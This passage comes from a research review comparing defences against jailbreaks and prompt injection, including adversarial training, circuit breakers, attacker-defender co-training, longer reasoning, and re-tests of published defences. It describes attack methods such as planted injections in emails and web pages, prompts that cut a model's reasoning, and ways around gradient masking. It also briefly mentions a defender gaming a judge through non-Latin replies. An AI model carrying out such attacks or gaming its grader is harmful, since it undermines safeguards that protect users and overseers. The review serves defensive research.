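*Latent adversarial training* applies the same idea deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts, f and g, where f turns the prompt into internal activations and g turns those into a reply. The attack changes the activations, and training minimises

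L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where y is the desired reply. PGD finds a δ of limited Euclidean size that steers the model towards a particular harmful reply. Casper and colleagues had used an untargeted version earlier that year, in which the attack only tries to make the correct reply less likely.

Both methods restore the perturbation limit, ε, that text attacks lack. This limit is only a convenience for training and doesn't describe what a real attacker may write. A rewording that keeps a request's meaning may move the activations much further than ε.

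### Attacker and defender trained together

Developers can also train an attacker model alongside the defender, so that the attacks stay in ordinary language and keep adapting. Liu and colleagues' 2025 method, Self-RedTeam, has one model alternate between the two roles, with each role's gain being the other's loss. AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues in the same year, trains two separate models on pairs of better and worse outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe both methods as predecessors of their AdvGRPO, which freezes each model in turn while training the other.

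AdvGRPO rewards the defender with

1 − A on harmful requests and H on harmless ones,

where A is a judge's score for how far the reply fulfils the harmful request and H is its score for helpfulness. Without the harmless requests, a defender that refused everything would get the full reward. The defender also gets nothing if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, since that could otherwise fool the judge.

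The attacker first trains alone, because otherwise the defender can win so easily that the attacker has no successes to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that defenders trained this way are about as safe as those trained with earlier methods and keep their general abilities. But they warn that the attacker relies on a few tricks, which may leave the defender weak against others.

AdvGRPO's compute is hard to compare with R2D2's. Generating a text takes about as many FLOPs as one forward pass over it, so each attack should take much less compute than GCG's 2,570 passes. However, AdvGRPO also trains the attacker, generates several attacks and replies for each request, and uses GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, to judge them. OpenAI has since trained attackers and defenders together on a much larger scale for GPT-Red.

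### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the internal activations that produce a harmful reply, whatever prompt led to them. The training uses no attacks, so if the method works, a developer needs examples of harmful replies but doesn't have to anticipate the attacks.

Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other receives a small set of trainable parameters. Let a(x) be the frozen copy's activations on a text x, and b(x) the trained copy's. The loss is

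c₁ · max(0, cos(a(x), b(x))) for harmful texts, plus
c₂ · ‖a(x) − b(x)‖ for harmless ones.

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first part therefore pushes the activations on harmful texts away from their original direction, until the model can no longer produce a coherent reply from them. The second part keeps the activations on harmless texts where they were. During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value, and c₂ rises from zero to that same value. Zou and colleagues included requests that only sound dangerous in the harmless set, to limit needless refusals.

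They tested the method on two models. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B.

| Share of harmful requests answered | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attack on input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

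R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but circuit breakers did much better overall. They also hardly affected the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test: 7.53, compared with 7.60 for the original model and 6.00 for R2D2. On Llama-3-8B, they reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. Zou and colleagues claimed that the method was "attack-agnostic" and worked even against powerful unseen attacks.

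R2D2 used the base version of Mistral, while the circuit breakers used a later version already trained to follow instructions, so the comparison between them is not matched. The attacks were also not entirely new, because Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using a separate set of ready-made attacks from HarmBench.

Circuit breakers still have a good claim to be a conceptual advance in this report's sense, because they change the training objective and remove the compute-heavy inner search. The loss itself is less clearly new, since a recent method for making models forget dangerous knowledge had already redirected activations in a similar way. The harmful behaviour may also not be gone, as Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reported a 100% success rate with a modified embedding attack.

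### More attacks, weaker defender

The experiments so far mostly compare training methods. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the attacks. It studies indirect prompt injection against agents, where refusing is not enough. For example, an agent has to ignore an instruction planted in an email but still use the rest of the email to finish the user's task.

He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice cases, each combining a user's task with a task an attacker wants done. Both tools train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and He and colleagues saved every injection that worked. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282, even though its settings allowed twice as many attempts (32,000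 against 16,000).

He and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the model on each collection. In one version of the training, the model imitated the actions it would have taken without the injection. In the other, it received a reward only if it finished the user's task and did not carry out the attacker's. They attacked each trained model with one static attack and two adaptive searches of up to about 250 attempts per case, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, and also trained on injections from their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

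| Highest attack success rate after training on injections from | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defender than RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups, but the tests used only 40 cases. The largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). A gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two defenders were equally robust. The other three gaps are one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defender, but weak evidence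 that PISmith's injections are worse for training.

The 40 cases were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones where static attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The 47.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an attack would succeed on ordinary tasks.

Differences in usefulness also complicate the comparison. Of 97 ordinary tasks, the undefended Qwen3-4B finished 60, the defender trained by reward on PISmith's injections finished 59, and the one trained by reward on RL-Hammer's finished 53. Some of RL-Hammer's advantage may therefore have come from making the agent less capable, since an agent that often fails at its own tasks may also fail at the attacker's. Lost capability may also partly explain why imitation looks like the more robust method in the table. With RL-Hammer's injections, imitation cut the number of ordinary tasks that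 Llama finished from 39 to 15.

### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues think that RL-Hammer and PISmith mostly reworded a few strategies, such as persuading the agent that the user's task was already complete. Both tools have rewards or settings meant to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

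To measure how varied the attack strategies were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm condensed the descriptions into up to 32 recurring strategies. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained attacks from a different source. The score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. The score for PISmith's strategies stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals.

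PIPETTE-Red uses the same rating, E, as part of its reward:

r = success · (1 − E).

Success is scored as 1 or 0. A successful injection adds 0.1 to the reward if known strategies explain it almost fully (E = 0.9), and 0.8 if it is unfamiliar (E = 0.2). PIPETTE-Red updates the list of strategies every 25 steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy. Its collections reached ratings of about 0.60 and 0.77.

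It also produced the most injections, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and the strongest defender in all four setups, so a collection's large size alone did no harm. But He and colleagues did not train on equal-sized samples from the three collections, which would have separated the effect of variety from that of volume. PIPETTE-Red also drew three times as many cases per step as the other tools and made fewer attempts at each, which could have added variety even without the new reward. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the gap.

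The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender learns. Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training adds a further reward for each token, which is higher when the token is more likely under a prompt to ignore the injection than under a prompt to follow it. Unlike a single reward at the end, these rewards show the agent which parts of a long sequence of actions went wrong.

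| Qwen3-4B trained on PIPETTE-Red's injections | Success rate of the static attack | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and the reward for each token | 1.4% | 64.9% |

Most of the robustness in this test came from training on the injections with a simple reward. The additions mainly improved usefulness, and the last gain was only four tasks out of 97. Under the stronger adaptive search, the full method reduced the attack success rate on the 40 hard cases from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B. The attacker in that search had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

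### Volume, variety and freshness

Mądry and colleagues found that, on images, a trained network easily resists old attacks, so fresh ones were essential. R2D2 and CAT likewise compute their attacks against the current model. PIPETTE instead collects all its injections from the undefended model and then trains the defender on them, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only during training.

Yet R2D2, which trains on fresh attacks of one kind, did poorly against PAIR, while PIPETTE's older but more varied injections produced defenders that withstood most adaptive searches. This suggests that variety matters more for language models than for image classifiers. The comparison is loose, because R2D2 defends against jailbreaks and PIPETTE against prompt injections, with different models and attackers. One explanation for the difference is that a strong attack such as PGD can search most of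 the relevant possibilities when the threat model allows only small changes to pixels, whereas a fresh attack can still be a variation on one the model already resists when the attacker can write anything.

The number of attempts alone seems to matter least. RL-Hammer made twice as many attempts as PISmith and found far fewer working injections, but its defender was no worse overall. More compute would probably help if it went into finding new strategies, and PIPETTE's reward is one way to direct it there. However, that reward requires two extra language models to describe and rate the successful injections. He and colleagues did not test whether RL-Hammer or PISmith would have found as many strategies with the same total compute.

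## Scaling studies on language models: compute on the attacking and defending side

Attackers and defenders both do better with more compute. To find out which side gains more, researchers need to vary the attacker's compute, the defender's compute and the size of the model in the same set of experiments. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which they call the first large public study of its kind.

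The experiments used two families of open models, Pythia (ten sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size.

Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks, which need no judge to identify mistakes. The models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether they had answered. The attack success rate here is the share of inputs a model got wrong under attack, out of those it got right without one.

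All three attacks add text to the input. The simplest tries ten random tokens at a time. GCG uses gradients to improve ten tokens step by step. BEAST, which needs no gradients, extends each of seven candidate endings with seven possible next tokens, keeps the best seven of the resulting 49, and repeats this until the endings are 25 tokens long.

### Size alone

On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. The chat models became steadily more robust with size, but they had already been through safety training. Ganguli and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that only their RLHF models became harder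 to attack as they grew.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect. The results roughly fit

p / (1 − p) = c·A^a,

where p is the attack success rate, A is the attack compute, and c and a are constants for each model and task. If a is 1.5, doubling the compute multiplies a low success rate by about 2.8. Howe and colleagues measured A as a fraction of the model's pretraining compute, because each query to a larger model takes more FLOPs. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, one millionth of pretraining is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs less than five seconds for that.

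If attack compute were less productive against larger models, the exponent a would fall as model size increased. Howe and colleagues tested this for GCG on Pythia in a February 2025 version of the paper.

| Task | Change in a per tenfold increase in size | Variation in a that size explains |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.42 | 78% |
| Helpfulness | −0.33 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | −0.24 | 18% |
| Spam | −0.08 | 9% |
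| Matching passwords | −0.02 | 0% |
| Word length | +0.07 | 2% |

Only film reviews and helpfulness show a clear decline.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples with GCG and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them drawn from the pool, favoring recent and effective attacks. The attack grew from 8 to 64 steps during training. On several tasks its success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers tends to lower it.

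Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given robustness, but they needed more FLOPs because each round takes more computation. That alone does not favour small models, since attacking a larger model also takes more FLOPs. Models of different sizes gained about equally from training, so a large model that started out more robust kept its lead but did not extend it.

Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack, but size did help when the adversarial text moved. When Howe and colleagues shifted it from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted text placed at the beginning. Moving ten tokens is a small change compared with what a person writing a jailbreak can do.

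### Reading the offence-defence plot

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed to fool a classifier 2% of the time against the compute already used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

A = k·D^s,

where D is the training compute and k is a constant. At a slope of 1, each doubling by the defender forces the attacker to double as well. Howe and colleagues report that the slope was below 1 at every model size, but they do not give values. In an earlier talk, Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, had described the relation in the Pythia data as proportional, which is a slope of about 1. Gleave is one of the paper's authors, so the true slopes may not be far below 1.

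Suppose that s is 0.8, an invented value, and a is 1.5, which is within the range measured on spam before adversarial training.

| Defender's compute | Attack compute needed for 2% success | Success rate if the attacker's compute grows as fast as the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 2.0% |
| 2x | 1.7x | 2.5% |
| 10x | 6.3x | 3.9% |
| 100x | 40x | 7.5% |
| 1,000x | 251x | 13.9% |

Each time the defender doubles its compute, the attacker can hold the attack success rate at 2% by using less than double its own previous compute. If the attacker also doubles its compute each time, the success rate slowly rises.

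The starting levels matter as well as the slope. On spam, adversarial training took roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of pretraining compute, while an attack on one email took roughly 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times less. But the defender trains once, while the attacker has to run a new attack for every email. If training takes as much compute as 10,000 attacks, an attacker who uses the same amount of compute and succeeds 2% of the time gets 200 emails past the filter. The attack is profitable only if those emails earn more than the compute costs.

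### Whether defence could win at larger sizes

Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could have the advantage in the long run. In their plot, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so when the defender spends a given share of pretraining compute, the attacker has to spend a larger share than with a smaller model. A developer who both enlarges the model and trains it longer could therefore follow a path with a slope above 1, even though the line for each single model is shallower. If that continued, attacks would eventually take more compute than defence.

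The evidence for this forecast is thin. The main plot is for spam, where size alone did not reliably help and hardly changed the exponent a. Larger models did not extend their lead during training. In his talk, Gleave said that the balance did not seem to change much with scale, because bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it normally does after release. Defence might well win at some size against an attacker restricted to ten tokens at the end of an email, but these experiments do not support the same forecast for attackers who can write what they like.

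Defenders have room to improve, since training on embedding attacks, as Xhonneux and colleagues did, takes far less compute than training on GCG. This reduction in compute would move the lines far to the left, but would not necessarily make them steeper.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker without access to the weights can't run GCG but can still make repeated attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites Hughes and colleagues (2024), who found that the success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who derived how such a law can arise.

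For a single request on which each attempt works with probability q, the chance that n independent attempts all fail falls exponentially, as (1 − q)ⁿ. Requests differ in difficulty, however, and the hard ones soon make up most of the remaining failures. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1),

which is close to a power law. Nine attempts leave 10% of requests unanswered and 99 attempts leave 1%. If q were 0.5 for every request, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%.

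In Hu and colleagues' best-of-N results, a single attempt succeeded on 8.5% of requests on average, and 120 attempts succeeded on 55.9%. If all requests had been equally difficult, 120 independent attempts would have succeeded on more than 99.9%. Because the single-attempt average doesn't determine the risk from persistent attackers, a developer has to measure success at several numbers of attempts and extrapolate from the curve.

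### Longer reasoning as a defence

Defenders can also spend compute while the model is answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and developers can set how long this reasoning lasts. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

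In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used an attacker model that revised its text up to 25 times. More examples or revisions made the attacks stronger, but for a fixed amount of attack effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose first, because the model needed some reasoning to follow an instruction to give seven times the correct answer.

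Zaremba and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted instructions in web pages that the model read to answer questions. In most settings, enough reasoning brought the attack success rate to zero. Longer reasoning also helped in most tests where the attacker optimised embeddings directly, but an attacker who could alter several embeddings without limit succeeded almost every time.

Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They stopped after finding 20 successful prompts per level, and Zaremba and colleagues tried each prompt on the other four levels.

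| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (longest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the effort a person needed to find an attack. With 20 successes per level, the small differences among the middle three levels could easily be chance. The doubling is also a much weaker effect than in the arithmetic tests, where success rates were near zero.

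The main exception was harmful requests, where the attacker model succeeded within a few attempts however long the defender reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker usually removed the harmful intent from a request and asked for general information on the subject. OpenAI's policy may allow a reply to such a request, but the grader counted it as a successful attack. The paper's examples make this explanation plausible for information with legitimate uses. But it is hard to test, because one could use it to dismiss almost any successful attack where the policy's limits are unclear, which is common in real safety policies.

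Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. One prompt caused o1-mini to reason less, which made it much easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At a given setting, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs where the model reasoned longest than on typical inputs, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the robustness benefit of longer reasoning on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, by controlling how long the models reasoned. But when they assumed an attacker could read the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, so the defence depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. A likely reason for the drop is that each extra step is another chance to write down the forbidden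 information, even if the final reply leaves it out.

The benefit of extra reasoning may also depend on a model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, the same increase in inference compute added more robustness to models that were already more robust, and differences in model size did not explain this. Adversarial training, or even light fine-tuning on attacked data, increased the robustness gained from later reasoning.

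Developers built reasoning models to improve general performance, and Zaremba and colleagues only made them reason longer, so the gain they measured counts as a gain from added compute. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning uses extra compute on every query, including harmless ones, unless the developer reserves it for high-stakes actions. It also tends to improve ordinary answers.

### The capability gap between attacker and target

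Panfilov and colleagues varied the general ability of the attacker and target models instead of the number of attempts. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them from refusing, then ran four attacks that imitate human red-teamers, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. An attack counted as successful on a request if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. Each pair's success rate is that of its best attack on 50 HarmBench requests.

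An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. For a given target, the success rate depended on the gap between the two scores. The median fit was

logit(success rate) = 1.73·(logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79,

where a is now the attacker's score, t is the target's, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). With equal scores, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 62% would succeed on 9% of requests against a target that scores 80%. With the roles reversed, the rate would be 68%.

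The best evidence for the relation is that a curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for OpenAI and Gemini reasoning models, which were not used in the fit. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, but later Llama releases returned to the trend. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the early models had heavier safety training, including adversarial training in one case, so such training can apparently outweigh a large gap in general ability.

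Newer models tend to have both higher scores and better safety training, so the curve can't show how much of their robustness comes from ability. It also leaves out the effect of training the attacker to attack, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. Such training more than doubled the single-message success rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, a much larger increase than any plausible change in its MMLU-Pro score would predict.

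These limits weaken the paper's forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. Panfilov and colleagues assume a human score of 89.8%, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. But people learn from earlier successes and reuse tricks on later requests, and an exam score doesn't measure that. An attacker's success also correlated more closely with its scores in social sciences such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. This suggests that persuasion matters, but the evidence is weak because the models improve at everything together.

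### Static tests, adaptive tests and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. It combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then correlated that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks, including those for robustness to static attacks, correlated closely with general capability and training compute. Robustness to dynamic attacks, which roughly correspond to adaptive ones, correlated relatively weakly with capability.

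A better score on a fixed set of attacks may therefore mean only that the model is larger or better trained in general. The improvement helps users who encounter those inputs, but it is not evidence of progress in defence, and the gain may not last once an attacker adapts.

Later papers disagree about what the same work found for jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues cite it for a negative correlation between robustness and pretraining compute, whereas Panfilov and colleagues cite it for a negative correlation between capability and the success of human-like jailbreaks, which would mean that more capable models are more robust. Both could be right if they refer to different attacks. Howe and colleagues' experiments don't support either correlation as a general rule, because the effect of model size varied by task until the models had been trained to resist attacks.

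## Re-tests of published defences: how many gains survived a stronger attack

Developers usually measure the robustness of their own defences, and they may stop looking for attacks once the ones they have tried fail. In a re-test, other researchers take a published defence, keep the threat model its developers chose, and design a stronger attack. If the attack succeeds, some or all of the reported gain was not real; otherwise the gain has survived, though a later attack could still succeed.

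### Gradient masking

Many false gains on images came from gradient masking, in which a defence removes the signal that guides the attack but leaves the weakness in place. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the classifier. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 changes nothing, because both values round to 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel to 105, which a budget of 8 allows, makes it round to 112, which changes the classifier's input by 16.

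*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of defence that mask gradients by design. The first includes a step, such as rounding, whose gradient is missing or wrong. The second alters the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. The third passes the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

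An attacker can get around each kind. If the defence rounds the image, the attacker can run it as usual but compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is approximate but accurate enough over many steps. If the defence makes random alterations, the attacker can average the gradient over many random choices. Averaging reduced the accuracy of one randomised ImageNet defence to zero. Its developers had reported 32.8% under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader version of that attack as computationally impossible. If the defence uses a long chain of computation, the attacker can replace the chain with a simpler approximation or rewrite the problem in variables that avoid it.

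Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, though these may not reveal every case:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks that do not use the network's gradients do better than attacks that do.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random changes within the budget fool the network when a gradient attack does not.
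- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. Yet images altered to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, a sign that the direct attack used to test it was not working properly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it using an approximate gradient and reduced its accuracy to 30%. They measured 47% for adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding had made the defence worse.

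### Four large re-tests

The earliest of the four re-tests, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), studied detectors, which try to recognise and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested defences whose developers had nearly all run their own adaptive attacks already. Nicholas Carlini worked on all four re-tests, so they are not fully independent.

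| Re-test | Defences | How the researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 image detectors | From the first seven papers on detection | 5 added no robustness, 3 added a little, 2 helped only on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 image defences | Uncertified defences at ICLR 2018, a major conference, that claimed to resist attackers with full access | 6 failed completely, 1 failed partly, 2 held |
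| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 image defences | Accepted at major conferences and illustrating different ideas | All 13 did substantially worse than reported |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 language-model defences | A wide range of techniques | Attack success rate above 90% against most |

These counts are not failure rates for defences in general. The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample, because it covers a whole category at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence per idea, but they chose before knowing the results and reported every case. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such agents can do only a limited range of tasks, but the twelve defences they tested still exclude a type that had a good chance of surviving.

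### How the image defences failed

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than reported, even when the attacker did not know a detector existed. The original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which examined a network's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector defeated it completely. Its changes to the images were 34% larger on average than those needed without the detector, but still invisible.

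Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One worked on MNIST because attacks altered pixels near the border, which are almost always blank in pictures of digits. On CIFAR-10, where borders are not blank, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary images.

Evaluation improved after these studies. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many developers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence and did not adapt it to their own. The developers of all but one defence accepted that the new attacks worked, and those of the remaining one did not reply.

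"The Odds are Odd" proposes detecting attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the network's scores change. It reports detecting 71.4% of attacks. PGD is easy to detect this way because it makes the network unusually confident in the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, which reduced detection to 17% or less. When they also averaged over the noise, detection fell to zero.

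Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the loss jump. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%. Running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 did not reliably raise the loss. Tramèr and colleagues then estimated the general slope around the image from 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. This attack used about two million evaluations per image, but the extra compute helped only after they changed how the attack measured the slope.

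"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" defeated 13 published defences using only well-known techniques. It concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13. This is also a reason for caution about leaderboard scores based on AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every model.

### Twelve defences for language models

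Nasr and colleagues re-tested three defences that add instructions to the prompt, three that retrain the model, four filters, and two that rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. They used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based token search, a model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and people. They ran only the most promising attacks against each defence. The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to exclude any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

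Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful replies, had average attack success rates of 3.8% and 9.8% in their developers' tests. A trained attacker model later reached 100% on HarmBench. The attacker was given a description of the defence, and its reward used the defender's token probabilities, which an ordinary user may not have. Rando and colleagues had warned in February 2025 that defences of this type resemble the image detectors that later attacks defeated.

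The prompt injection results can be compared more closely because the researchers ran the same evolutionary search on each model with and without defences. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B retrained to resist injections, and its developers reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. PIGuard is a filter, and Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt so that the model can tell the user's task from untrusted text. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and counted as successful if any of them worked.

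| Model and defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

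The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer could have added a useless filter to that model and reported a perfect score.

Some gains survived. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate against Gemini from 100% to 71%, although the agent then finished only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences added no robustness, but in their own results Spotlighting lowered the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% over 80 scenarios, and the agent stayed just as useful. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to sampling alone. However, Spotlighting made almost no difference to the other three models, and the search's results vary a good deal from run to run. The researchers expect that several parallel searches would defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

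On 29 scenarios that both human participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all. The comparison favours the participants, because many of them attacked each scenario independently while the search ran once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Fixed attacks and attacks computed during training

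The two defences that held in 2018 both used adversarial training, but one was much more robust than the other. Mądry and colleagues' method, which runs PGD against the current network throughout training, kept a robust accuracy of 47%. Cascade adversarial training takes its multi-step attacks from a network trained earlier and adds one-step attacks, which need little compute. At about half the perturbation budget, its robust accuracy was about 15%, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

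Most of the gain from PGD training has survived re-testing. Mądry and colleagues' model scores less than two points lower on AutoAttack than in its original test. But computing attacks during training helps only if the attacks are strong. Networks with thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All were also trained this way, but these defences masked the gradients, which weakened the training attacks, and the networks ended up less robust than ones trained with PGD alone.

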